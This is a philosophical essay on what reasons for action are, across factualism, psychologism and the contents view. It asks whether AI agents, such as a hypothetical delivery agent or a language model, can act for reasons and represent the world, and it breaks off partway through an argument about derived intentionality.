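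Philosophers have proposed three kinds of thing that the agent's reason might be. *Factualism* is the view that reasons are facts, such as the fact that the railway has cancelled the train. *Psychologism* is the view that the reasons for which we act are mental states, or facts about them, such as the agent's believing that the railway has cancelled the train. On the *contents view*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls propositionalism, reasons are propositions, true or false, that the agent represents. The agent's reason would then be *that the railway has cancelled the train*, whether or not it has. (The example takes for granted that the agent can believe and want things.)

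The dispute is mostly about motivating reasons, the considerations that agents act on. Most philosophers accept that normative reasons, which favour an action whether or not anyone knows of them, are facts, but they disagree about what a fact is. Some identify facts with true propositions. Jonathan Dancy objects that a reason has to be a way the world is, while a proposition only represents the way the world is, so he takes reasons to be states of affairs.

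An author can therefore hold one view of normative reasons and another of motivating reasons. In the second half of the twentieth century, philosophers commonly took normative reasons to be facts and motivating reasons to be mental states. Some of their disagreements were also about terminology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Michael Smith used "motivating reason" for the desire and belief that explain an action, while Dancy used it for the consideration that the agent took to favour acting. Both could therefore be right, Smith about what explains actions and Dancy about the considerations on which agents act.

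The word "belief" causes a similar confusion, which Alvarez (2018) tries to clear up in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*. Someone's belief can be her believing something or *what* she believes. If we say that Othello killed Desdemona because of his belief that she was unfaithful, we may mean a fact about Othello's mind or an alleged fact about Desdemona's conduct, and either could be the case without the other. The statement "The agent's reason was its belief that the railway had cancelled the train" therefore supports psychologism only if "belief" means the agent's believing. If "belief" means what the agent believes, the statement fits the contents view, and also factualism if the belief is true.

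### Davidson's pairs of belief and desire

Philosophers usually treat Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), as the starting point for psychologism. In it he holds that anyone who acts for a reason has a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles and passing urges. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason* for the action. On this account, if the delivery agent cancels its booking on the train, its primary reason might be that it wants to cancel useless bookings and believes that it is cancelling one.

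The belief has to concern the action under a particular description. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is at home. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action under two descriptions, but his wish for light is a reason only for flipping the switch. Similarly, when the delivery agent cancels its booking, it may free a space for a rival firm's parcel, but the fact that the booking is useless is not a reason to help the rival.

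Davidson's second thesis is that the primary reason for an action is its cause. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied this. They held that a reason explains an action by redescribing it so that it fits a familiar pattern. For example, when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling, we understand what he did. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but he pointed out that we can also redescribe something by giving its cause, as when we call an injury a burn. Fitting the pattern also isn't enough to explain an action. The driver may be near a turn and know that he ought to signal and how to do it, yet raise his arm only to wave to a friend. He had a reason to raise his arm, but it isn't *why* he raised it. Davidson thought that his opponents could not explain this "why" without causation.

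His paper also suggests an argument that reasons are mental states, which runs as follows:

1. The reason for which someone acts must help to explain why she acts.
2. A fact cannot explain what she does unless she is aware of it. If you step on my toes, that doesn't explain why I step on yours unless I believe that you did it.
3. If my belief is false, it still explains my action, although there is no corresponding fact.
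4. So in every case, what explains the action is a state of the agent, and that state is the reason.

By this argument, the delivery agent has the same reason whether the notice is correct or mistaken. The argument also fits the fact that the agent would have kept its booking if it had not believed that the train was cancelled, even if the railway really had cancelled the train.

Opponents can challenge the argument's second premise and its final step. The second premise shows that the agent must know or believe a fact before that fact can explain what it does, but this awareness may be only what Dancy calls an *enabling condition*. A match needs oxygen to light, but we can still explain why it lit by saying that someone struck it. On the final step, Alvarez accepts that a false belief can explain an action only through a fact about the agent's mind. But that fact is an explanatory reason,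 and it need not be what the agent took to favour its action. Even if every explanation of an action had to mention a mental state, motivating reasons could still be something other than mental states.

Anscombe rejected both the causal and the psychological parts of Davidson's account. On Singh's interpretation in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, to ask for someone's reason is to ask what made sense of the action from her point of view, not what produced it. If a man told the truth out of love of truth, naming this motive interprets what he did, but the motive need not be an earlier event in his mind that caused the action. His mental states are involved, since he has to see his action in a certain light, but the reason is not one of them. Anscombe's view avoids the problem of the climber whose grip loosens, but it makes Davidson's question of which reason someone acted on hard to answer,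 since several reasons may make equally good sense of the action.

One can accept Davidson's point about causes and still deny that reasons are mental states. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, compares reasons with the distance between two bodies. The distance is part of the causal explanation of how strongly the bodies attract each other, even though it is gravity that pulls them together. Likewise, the fact that the railway has cancelled the train can be part of the causal explanation of why the booking changes, even though it is the delivery agent that changes it.

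### Acting for the very reason that favours the act

Dancy's best-known argument against psychologism starts from what he calls the *normative constraint*, which is the first step here:

1. It must be possible to act for a good reason, meaning a reason that favours what one does.
2. Someone acts for a good reason only if her motivating reason is the very thing that favours her action.
3. What favours an action is a fact.
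4. A mental state is not a fact and could not be one.
5. So if motivating reasons were mental states, nobody could ever act for a good reason.

When the notice is correct, the cancellation counts against the agent's plan. If the agent's reason for dropping the plan were its state of believing, the agent would have acted for something other than the cancellation, even though nothing had gone wrong.

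A defender of psychologism can avoid the fourth step by saying that reasons are facts *about* mental states. Such facts sometimes favour actions. In Alvarez's example, if I believe that light bulbs are spying on me, the fact that I believe this is a reason to see a psychiatrist. Dancy describes a climber whose belief that a cliff is crumbling will make her nervous and more likely to fall, so she has a reason to avoid the cliff even if the rock is sound. But the light bulb example also shows why these cases are unusual. If I acted on *what* I believed, I would unscrew the bulbs. I would see a psychiatrist only if I thought about the fact that I believed it.

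Stout makes the same point with a football referee. The rule is to blow the final whistle when 90 minutes have been played, not counting time lost to injuries. If the referee blows it after 85 minutes because he has lost track of the time, he has made a mistake. But if the rule were to blow the whistle when he *believed* that 90 minutes had been played, he would have followed it. Othello's despair also supports this. He is horrified to learn that Desdemona was faithful. If he had taken the fact that he believed she was unfaithful to justify killing her, this discovery would not have removed his justification, because it would still be true that he had believed it.

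The second step is the most open to challenge. Susanne Mantel denies that the motivating reason has to be identical with the normative one. It might be enough for the agent's mental state to have the right content, so that someone who acts on a true belief about a cancellation would count as acting for a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the content is the reason, this is no longer psychologism, and if the state is the reason, it is unclear how the proposal answers Dancy. This objection seems too quick, because a defender could hold that acting for a good reason consists in being moved by a state that represents it correctly. Dancy's argument therefore persuades only those who already accept that the two reasons must be identical.

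The way people deliberate is better evidence against psychologism. A dispatcher deciding what to do about a parcel thinks about trains, vans and closing times, and hardly ever about her own beliefs. If a motivating reason is what she takes to favour her choice, it will rarely be a fact about her mind. Stout adds that some philosophers accept that facts can justify actions but hold that only mental states cause them. On their view, reason's role ends once the agent has the right beliefs and desires, and it does not guide how these turn into behaviour. They could answer that the beliefs keep changing as the agent acts. Still, psychologism about motivating reasons is now a minority view.

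### When the notice is mistaken

If reasons are facts, it is hard to say what the delivery agent's reason was when the clerk sent the notice by mistake. The contents view has a simple answer, which one can set out as an argument:

1. An agent's motivating reason is the consideration from which it reasons to its action.
2. The delivery agent reasons from the same consideration, that the railway has cancelled the train, whether the notice is correct or mistaken.
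3. If the notice is mistaken, this consideration is false.
4. So a motivating reason can be a false proposition.

Dancy's view has a similar result, except that the reason is a state of affairs that does not obtain. In Derek Parfit's example, a hotel guest sees smoke coming from under her door and jumps out of the window, although there is no fire. According to *Pluralism about practical reasons and reason explanations* (2021), the reason for which she jumps is that there is a fire, which is a possible fact but not an actual one.

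Factualists object that this conflicts with how we use the word "reason". Peter Unger observed that we contradict ourselves if we say that a man's reason was that the shop was about to close, and then add that it wasn't. We can say without contradiction that he *believed* it was about to close, but it wasn't. So "his reason was that" seems to require what follows to be true, as "he knew that" does. But Stout finds "the reason you blew the whistle was that 90 minutes had been played" much worse than "your reason was that 90 minutes had been played" when they hadn't been, because "your reason" can mean what you *took* the reason to be. If so, both sides can claim some support from ordinary speech.

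A falsehood also makes a poor explanation. The railway had not cancelled the train, so a cancellation does not explain why the agent dropped its plan. In 2000, Dancy accepted that what explains an action need not be true, which most philosophers found unacceptable. By 2014 he held instead that what explains the action is *that the agent acted for the reason* that the railway had cancelled the train, which can be true even if the train is running. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, what explains the action differs from what motivated the agent, and Dancy had wanted them to be the same. Other defenders of the contents view can accept this difference, as Alvarez does.

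Alvarez answers that the mistaken agent acts on an *apparent reason*, something the agent takes to be a fact and treats as a reason but that is neither. We can explain the action and make sense of it by saying what the agent believed, but the agent didn't act for a reason.

John Turri's objection to this kind of view, made about reasons for belief, is that a bad reason is still a reason, just as a defective knife is still a knife. Alvarez compares the false belief to a fake. In 2005 a man paid £100,000 for what he thought was a painting by Chagall, and in 2014 he learned that it was a forgery. He didn't own a Chagall at all, not even a bad one. Evidence works the same way. Suppose the police arrest someone because a witness reports seeing him near the scene of a crime, and it turns out that the witness saw someone else. The sighting is then no evidence against him, rather than weak evidence.

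Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath raise a more serious objection about rationality. Ernie and Bernie each order a gin and tonic, and each reaches for the glass the bartender puts in front of him. Ernie's glass contains what he ordered, but Bernie's contains petrol and tonic. They seem equally rational. According to Comesaña and McGrath, people act rationally only if they act for reasons that make their actions reasonable. Bernie must therefore have acted for a reason, and that reason was a false belief.

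A factualist can answer that both men had real reasons, because both drinks looked right and the bartender had described both as gin and tonic. The delivery agent is in a similar position, since it did receive a notice from the railway, even if the notice was wrong. Comesaña and McGrath reply that Ernie would then implausibly be more rational than Bernie, because he would have the additional reason that his glass contained gin and tonic. Alvarez gives a better answer by rejecting their principle. She suggests that acting rationally requires acting for real *or apparent* reasons that make the action reasonable, based on reasonable beliefs.

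This answer works, but it gives apparent reasons the same role in rational action as real ones, so the remaining dispute about whether to call them reasons looks partly verbal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the substantial question is which role is essential to being a reason. A falsehood can be a reason if reasons need only serve as premises in reasoning, but not if they must be able to determine what someone ought to do, or to explain things. Judging whether the delivery agent *should* have dropped its plan requires the stricter notion, while judging whether it reasoned well requires the looser one.

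### Two kinds of case

On the contents view, an agent has the same kind of reason whether its belief is true or false. Jennifer Hornsby rejects this in her *disjunctive* view. In her example, Sam goes to a café on Beech Street because he believes that Ann is there. If he knows that she is there, his reason is a fact. If she isn't there, he still has a reason, but a different kind, which we state by saying what he believes. In support, Hornsby points out that an onlooker who knows what Sam believes, but not whether it is true, can tell us Sam's reason. Alvarez replies that the onlooker knows what motivated Sam, but this doesn't settle whether it was a reason or only an apparent one.

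The table shows what the delivery agent's motivating reason would be on each view.

| View | If the railway has cancelled the train | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologism, as in Davidson | wanting to cancel useless bookings, and believing that this is one | the same |
| Psychologism about facts | the fact that the agent believes that the railway has cancelled the train | the same |
| Factualism, as in Alvarez | the fact that the railway has cancelled the train | no reason, only the apparent reason that the railway has cancelled the train |
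| Dancy's states of affairs | the railway's having cancelled the train, which obtains | the same state of affairs, which does not obtain |
| Contents view | the true proposition that the railway has cancelled the train | the same proposition, which is false |
| Hornsby's disjunctive view | the fact that the railway has cancelled the train | what the agent believes, which is a reason of another kind |

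On Alvarez's and Hornsby's views, the agent's reason depends partly on what happened at the railway, even though the agent can't tell the two cases apart. Knowledge also depends partly on the facts. Someone who knows that it is raining and someone who only thinks so may feel equally sure.

Hornsby and several others also hold that a belief must amount to knowledge before the agent can act in the light of the fact. In John Hyman's example, a gambler bets on the horse Pegasus because of a hunch. Pegasus wins, but the gambler was lucky, not guided by the fact that Pegasus would win. Having good grounds isn't always enough either. If you leave for an appointment because you glanced at a clock that had stopped at five, you aren't guided by the fact that it's five o'clock, even if it is.

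The delivery agent could be lucky in the same way. Suppose the clerk means to announce that tomorrow's train is not running but enters today's date. Meanwhile, the railway has cancelled today's train because of a storm but has not yet told anyone. The agent reasonably and correctly believes that the railway has cancelled today's train. But if acting in the light of a fact requires knowledge, the agent did not drop its plan in the light of the cancellation.

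Dustin Locke disputes the requirement with a well-known example. A man drives through an area full of fake barn fronts and happens to see the only real barn. Most philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. Yet if he drives towards it, Locke argues, he is guided by the fact that it is a barn. Even if Locke is right, the storm case differs because the driver sees the barn itself, whereas today's cancellation had no effect on the notice. The agent would have received the same notice and dropped its plan even if there had been no storm. So even someone who thinks the knowledge requirement is too strict should deny that the agent responded to today's cancellation.

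### Goals and rules

On all of these views except Hornsby's, reasons are a single kind of thing. *Pluralism about practical reasons and reason explanations* argues that motivating reasons include goals and normative facts as well as ordinary states of affairs.

If someone asks why a woman is running to the bus stop, a natural answer is "To catch the bus". Her goal is not a fact, because she hasn't caught the bus yet. It isn't obviously a proposition either. Suppose Boris finds it hard to refuse his friend Jack anything, so he plans to give himself a pep talk to get himself to say no. Dilara has no such difficulty and just intends to say no. Describing Dilara's goal as *that she says no to Jack* makes it sound like something she has to bring about in herself, as Boris does.

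Alvarez replies that goals do not serve as premises in reasoning. The woman can reason from the fact that running is a way to catch the bus, but not from *to catch the bus*. Alvarez also argues that if goals were reasons, a dog digging for a bone would be acting for a reason. The pluralists accept that the dog acts for a reason. They also deny that a reason has to be a premise, since citing a goal can answer the question of why someone acted.

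The pluralists would treat the delivery agent's goal and the consideration it acts on as two kinds of motivating reason. Whichever terms we use, the two play different roles. The agent aims to deliver the parcel by morning, and the fact that a van arrives at six means that booking it would serve that aim. Neither the aim nor the fact favours booking the van without the other.

The pluralists argue for normative facts using the example of Julie, a child who puts her shoes in the cabinet because that is the rule at her daycare centre, though she would rather drop them on the floor. They call this explanation of her action *enkratic* because it goes directly from what she ought to do to her doing it. A *teleological* explanation instead cites something good to achieve and a means of achieving it. One can try to make Julie's case teleological by giving her the goal of following the rule, but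 then "goal" covers anything she does willingly.

The pluralists also cite a 2011 study in which three-year-olds predicted other people's behaviour better from rules than from facts about mental states. This finding is evidence about how children understand action, but it doesn't show what motivates the people whose behaviour they predict.

Someone might object that a rule is never itself a reason. On this view, the reason to put the shoes away is that other children could trip over them, and the rule is only a sign that some such reason exists. The pluralists answer that the reasons for having a rule differ from the reason the rule provides. A parent may refrain from hitting a child because it is wrong, without knowing what makes it wrong.

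The difference can affect what an agent does. Suppose the delivery office has a rule against keeping bookings on cancelled trains. One agent drops its booking because of the rule, and another because a train that isn't running can't carry the parcel. If the office abolished the rule, only the second agent would still have its reason to drop the booking. Both reasons could be facts, so the factualist can accept this part of the pluralist proposal. Alvarez herself accepts that normative facts can motivate.

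### Awareness that the response is appropriate

Christine Korsgaard thinks the debate over whether reasons are facts or mental states leaves something out. In *Acting for a reason*, Korsgaard (2008) argues that someone motivated by a reason responds to a certain content while conscious that this is an appropriate response to it. If the dispatcher cancels the booking for a reason, the news causes her decision, and she also sees that decision as the right response to the news.

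Korsgaard finds this feature only in Aristotle's and Kant's accounts of action, and it leads her to a different view of what a reason is. *Korsgaard, Reasons, and an Internalist Problem* (2009), a blog post, quotes her view that the right candidate is the *maxim* or *logos* of an action. A maxim expresses the agent's endorsement of doing a certain act for the sake of a certain end. The dispatcher's maxim might be "I will cancel this booking in order to send the parcel another way". According to Korsgaard, when we ask for someone's reason, we may really want a complete description of the person's action that shows why they thought it worth doing.

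Korsgaard's condition is stricter than Schlosser's account of taking something as a reason, which requires the agent to be aware that a consideration disposes her to act, but not that acting on it is appropriate. Her condition also seems to exclude Huckleberry Finn, who responds to Jim as a person but is convinced that this response is wrong. Anyone who agrees with Arpaly that Huck acts for a good moral reason must weaken or reject Korsgaard's condition.

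It also threatens to start a regress, like the one that arises if taking something as a reason always requires a further judgment. McAninch (2014), in *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, calls the requirement that an agent recognise a consideration as a reason and be moved by that recognition the *guidance condition*. He interprets Korsgaard's later work on the constitutive principles of action as partly an attempt to stop the regress, and argues that the attempt fails. He asks whether the guidance condition also applies to following a principle. If it does, the agent must recognise a reason to follow the principle, and the regress begins again. If it doesn't, Korsgaard has to explain why acting for a reason requires such recognition but following a principle doesn't.

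She might reply that the awareness is part of the response, not a separate step that needs its own reason. The dispatcher sees the cancelled train as useless for her purpose, and seeing it that way is part of dropping it. That would stop the regress but not settle whether reasons are facts or contents. If the clerk had sent the notice by mistake, the dispatcher would be just as conscious that dropping the train was the appropriate response to what she believed.

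## What a machine needs in order to act for a reason

A train's cancellation can be the delivery agent's reason for dropping its plan only if the agent has some internal connection to the cancellation. The kind of connection it needs depends on what reasons are. If reasons are mental states, the agent needs a belief that the railway has cancelled the train and a relevant desire or other pro attitude, and the two must together cause the change of plan in the right way. If reasons are represented contents, the agent needs a state that can be true or false, and it must reason from what that state represents. If reasons are facts, the cancellation is already a reason, and the agent only needs access to it.

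Even if factualism is true, a fact can be an agent's motivating reason only if the agent is aware of it in some way. Someone who doubts that software has a mind can still accept that the railway cancelled the train, that this counts against taking the parcel to the station, and that the program changed its booking as a result. These claims establish that the cancellation is a normative and an explanatory reason, but not that it is the program's motivating reason.

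Starzak and Schlicht (2023), in *Can affordances be reasons?*, favour factualism but point out that its defenders usually fill this gap by requiring the agent to endorse the reason explicitly, which brings back the beliefs and desires of psychologism. The two sides then disagree about whether these states are part of the reason or a condition for having it, but on either view a machine without beliefs could not act for a reason.

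Factualism can be the harder view to satisfy, because an agent that relies on a mistaken notice has only what Alvarez calls an apparent reason. To make the agent act for real reasons, an engineer would have to give it reliable sources of information as well as the right internal states.

### An argument from autonomous weapons

A well-known argument that machines cannot act for reasons comes from the ethics of war. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, objected to weapons that choose their own targets, even if they choose as well as human soldiers would. One of their objections was that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules for a computer to follow. The other concerns reasons, and one can reconstruct it like this:

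1. An agent acts for a reason only if a belief and a desire cause its action in the right way, or if it takes some consideration as a reason for the action.
2. Artificial systems have no beliefs or desires.
3. Taking a consideration as a reason also requires an attitude. For Scanlon, this is something like a belief about what counts as a reason. For Mark Schroeder, the consideration must strike the agent as salient when it thinks about the action. Artificial systems have neither attitude.
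4. So artificial systems cannot act for reasons, and therefore cannot act for the right reasons.
5. There is a serious moral objection to letting something that cannot act for the right reasons decide whom to kill.
6. So there is a serious moral objection to autonomous weapons, although other considerations could outweigh it.

They support the fifth step by comparing the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who cannot appreciate moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about a policy of sending such soldiers to war, even if they shot only legitimate targets.

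Only the first four steps matter for the delivery agent. Purves and his co-authors had in mind narrow weapons systems, which made sophisticated decisions about targets but could not play chess, answer quiz questions, diagnose an illness from symptoms or pass for human in conversation. It is easy to accept that such a system has no beliefs. Language models can do all these things to some degree, so an argument that relied on the weapons being narrow would not apply to them.

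But the second and third steps do not rely on this. Purves and colleagues say that AI in general cannot have the attitudes that Scanlon and Schroeder describe. They also consider whether engineers might one day replicate a human mind, and reply that only a small minority is confident of this and that many philosophers think there are conclusive counterexamples. So these two steps are meant to apply to any AI, including a language model agent that books vans.

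Two of the three authors later gave a more cautious version. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins hold that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require some kind of phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience, such as the way pain feels). They think engineers are decades away from building this into a machine, if they ever can. Their claim that machines cannot act for reasons is therefore partly a forecast, and it depends on a link between belief and experience.

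*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) denies that belief and desire require experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without craving one. Semler adds that the main theories take belief to be an internal representation, a pattern of behaviour or a causal role, and that none of these requires experience. On her account, a system takes information as a reason if the information features as a reason when the system evaluates its options.

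One could object that these believers are all conscious, even if the particular belief has no feel. Perhaps a belief about Switzerland counts as a belief only because its owner could bring it to mind. Semler's examples don't rule this out, but given her survey of theories, anyone who thinks that a belief needs a conscious owner has to say what consciousness adds to a state that already represents the world and guides action. Semler complains that critics of autonomous weapons never explain this. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also concludes that the 2015 argument is unsound.

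Another weak point in the argument is a concession about landmines. Purves and his co-authors accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that ordinary landmines do not, because only the discriminating mine would choose whom to kill. But if it chooses between people by their features, something in it has to register those features and favour one option because of them, which is a large part of taking a consideration as a reason. If the mine "chooses" only in a loose sense, it is less clear why it faces an extra objection.

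Even if the argument succeeds, it does not clearly favour human soldiers. Skerker and colleagues observe that a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that such a weapon would be morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reason. The article also raises the possibility that the weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons. Similarly, one might say that the delivery firm acts for a reason through its program. This is plausible for a general policy, such as giving up cancelled trains, but less plausible for a particular decision that nobody at the firm foresaw, because nobody there had a reason for it in mind.

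In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) asks the question without relying on the example of weapons. We can explain what a robot did by citing how people programmed it (the *structuring cause*) and what happened around it at the time (the *triggering cause*). Both are explanatory reasons, and Sandis asks whether a robot can also have motivating reasons, which are reasons it acts for. For example, oversleeping may merely explain why someone missed a lecture, but it can also be her reason for seeing a doctor.

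A complete causal explanation of the delivery program would not settle Sandis's question. The dispatcher's training is a structuring cause of what she does at four o'clock, and the notice is a triggering cause, but nobody concludes from this that she dropped her plan for no reason. Whether she or the program acts for a reason depends on whether these causes work through something that counts as taking the cancellation to be a reason. Research on animals suggests that what counts could be quite modest.

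### Dogs, footballers and bacteria

Few people doubt that dogs perceive and want things, but dogs cannot tell us their reasons. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock argues that animals can still act in the light of reasons, if reasons are facts and not mental states. When a dog hears a key in the lock and runs to the door, the fact that its owner is home could be its reason. The dog has to be aware of that fact, but it doesn't have to think about its own beliefs or about reasons as such.

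Alvarez is also a factualist, but she denies that a dog digging for a bone acts for a reason, because the dog has a purpose but no premises to reason from. She and Glock agree about what reasons are, so they must disagree about how an agent has to be related to a fact in order to act on it.

The usual answer is that the agent must explicitly endorse the reason. Starzak and Schlicht, following Arruda and Povinelli, describe this as requiring that the agent be aware of the reason as her own and understand that it favours the action, and that the reason come from her deliberation or be able to figure in it. This requirement rules out dogs, but it also rules out much of what people do. A professional footballer who dribbles to the left of a defender is surely acting for a reason, although she endorses nothing as she runs. There is also a good deal of psychological evidence that people's accounts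 of their own reasons are often rationalisations they produce afterwards.

Starzak and Schlicht therefore consider whether *affordances* can be reasons. An affordance is the psychologist James Gibson's term for an opportunity for action that an environment offers to a particular creature. For example, a cup affords grasping to a creature with hands. The affordance is relative to the creature but still objective, because whether you can grasp the cup doesn't depend on your opinion. If facts can be relative to an agent, then an affordance can be a fact, and so perhaps a reason. The agent would only need to respond to it through skills and habits acquired by practice, as the footballer does, and would not have to endorse it.

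The proposal has difficulties, which its authors acknowledge. Most situations offer many affordances, so an affordance alone doesn't explain why the agent acted on that one rather than another. Some affordances are also available only to agents who know a good deal. An American letter box and litter bin allow roughly the same movements, so someone who wants to post a letter has to know which is which and how the postal service works. The agent's own cognition must therefore contribute something.

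An account of acting for a reason can also be too broad. Bacteria also respond to opportunities, but more or less automatically. Starzak and Schlicht, following Fred Dretske, suggest that learning makes the difference, because an agent that repeats actions with good outcomes and changes those with bad ones has something like an evaluative perspective of its own. They leave open which kinds of learning are sufficient.

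By this standard, a delivery system trained by reinforcement learning might do better than a program with written rules. It has learned from outcomes to treat a cancelled train as calling for a van, and like the footballer it does so without endorsing anything. Engineers chose its reward, so one could object that the evaluative perspective is really theirs, but dogs didn't choose what they find rewarding either, since evolution largely settled that. A more serious objection is that developers usually fix a system's weights before releasing it. A dog that keeps finding an empty bowl will stop going to it, but the released system might repeat the same mistake indefinitely unless its notes or inputs show what went wrong.

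The idea of affordances fits an agent that encounters its opportunities directly. But the delivery agent never sees the train and learns of the cancellation only from a line of text. To act on the cancellation, it needs some state that is about the train. The contents view also requires such a state, and psychologism requires a belief to be one.

### How a state could be about a train

Philosophers have several theories of what gives a state its content. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein apply each in turn to language models. They look for content in a model's *activations*, the temporary patterns of activity in the network while it processes text, rather than in the words it prints.

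On *informational* theories, a state can represent something only if the state carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Dretske required that, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of what the state indicates be 1. Other theorists require only that the state raise this probability. Researchers can test for information with a *probe*, a small separate program that they train to predict some feature of the input from the activations alone.

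Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves even though the researchers did not describe the board or the rules to it. They could then use probes to determine from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

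A theory of content also has to allow for mistakes. If a state could represent that the railway has cancelled the train only when this was true, the clerk's mistaken notice could not lead the agent to represent a cancellation that never happened. Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it carried information about while the agent was learning to use it. The delivery agent's state could then represent a cancellation when there is none, because it depended on real cancellations during training.

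*Causal* theories hold that a state represents what causes it in the right way. This explains why a photograph of one identical twin is not a photograph of the other, although it resembles both equally. Language models seem not to meet this condition, because cats do not cause a model's activations about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model, so a long causal chain connects cats to the activations. They add that a state need not be caused directly by what it represents. Falling air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and a coming storm, so the reading can represent the storm although neither causes the other.

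In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) points out another problem with long chains. People often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so a word's occurrence is a poor guide to the presence of what it refers to. This is less of a problem for the delivery agent than for a chatbot, because the railway normally issues a cancellation notice only when it has cancelled a train. A short and fairly reliable chain therefore connects what the railway did that afternoon to the agent's state at four o'clock.

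Jerry Fodor, who defended a causal theory, also required representations to cause behaviour. A probe might extract information that the model never uses. Researchers ruled this out for Othello-GPT by editing the activations that the probe had linked to a square, which changed the model's predictions to fit the altered board. The model was therefore using its internal board to choose moves, though later work suggests that it did so through thousands of separate rules of thumb rather than a few principles. Success at Othello also does not show that a model can represent things outside its text, because the game's rules are in effect a grammar for which moves are permissible.

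### Is the model tracking the world or the words?

*Structural* theories may be better suited to that problem. They hold that a set of internal states represents a set of things when relations among the states mirror relations among the things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. For example, *place cells* in a rat's brain are active when the rat is at particular locations, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together.

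Researchers have found such correspondences in language models. In models trained only on text, words for similar colours produce more similar activations than words for dissimilar colours. The effect is modest but statistically significant. In other models, activations for historical events are ordered by date, and those for places reflect their latitude and longitude.

But correspondences are cheap. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog does not thereby represent asteroids. For a correspondence to give states their content, he argues, the system must *exploit* it, which involves two things:

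- **Causal sensitivity.** The relations among the internal states must affect what the system does next.
- **Success relevance.** How well the system performs its task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one.

Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity. Researchers asked language models for the capital of Poland and found that, at certain layers, the network added a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it moved towards "Beijing", and with "Somalia", towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so adding this vector is at best part of the mechanism.

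Success relevance is harder to establish because the statistics of language also mirror the world to some extent. A model's internal structure could match real capitals only because it matches the way people write about them. To decide between the facts and the statistics, Williams asks what counts as success for the model. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and most people go on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then the wrong answer if the model's task is to state the facts, but still the right one if its task is to predict the next word.

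Williams looks for the answer in how developers trained the model, an idea he takes from *teleosemantic* theories. On these theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which depends on what some process of selection favoured. Certain cells in a toad's visual system respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured toads with these cells because they caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training is selective in the relevant sense. Training adjusts the weights directly towards fewer errors, whereas evolution makes random changes and keeps the best, but they see no reason why this difference should matter for what the model's states represent.

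Williams separates two stages of training. Pre-training rewards only the prediction of the next token, so a false but likely continuation counts as success. The later stage uses people's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so an answer can score badly *because* it is false. The later stage can therefore give a model the task of giving true answers, whereas a model with only pre-training has the task of giving probable ones. Such a model might still represent countries' real capitals as a step towards predicting what people will write.

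This distinction is helpful, but human ratings reward answers that *seem* true to the raters, which may be false. The delivery agent is a clearer case. If developers reward it when parcels arrive, not when its messages sound competent, a state that tracks which trains are actually running will help it succeed, while one that tracks only how people write about trains will not. A delivery agent with a booking tool is much like the systems that act in a web browser, which Williams calls an interesting intermediate case.

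He also describes an experiment that could decide between the two explanations. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people mention Australia more often with Sydney. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which change improves its performance. Chen and colleagues ran a related experiment, but it tested only one of the explanations. They pushed two models' activations for a city away from its true latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming its country. Since both models had only pre-training, Williams thinks the experimenters should have measured how probable the answers were rather than how accurate they were.

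Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. Williams considers this a serious possibility that needs more experiments. Much of this difference comes from their methods. Goldstein and Levinstein check whether models meet the conditions of each theory, while Williams requires ruling out a specific alternative. His standard is more useful for the delivery agent, because we want to know whether the agent is responding to the cancellation or only to wording that usually accompanies cancellations.

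### Borrowed meaning

One could accept all of this evidence and still think that a machine's states get their meaning only from the people who build and use it. Philosophers distinguish *original* or *intrinsic* intentionality, which a state has in its own right, from *derived* intentionality, which it has because someone interprets it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, gives an example of each. If you think "There is a dog in the yard", your thought means something to you, and you are mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C when the day is colder is broken rather than mistaken, and its display is about the temperature only because people read it that way.

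Keshet's case that language models are like the thermometer comes down to this:

1. A system's states have intrinsic content only if they mean something *for the system*, and not just for observers.
2. A language model learns statistical relations between tokens and has no access to what they refer to.
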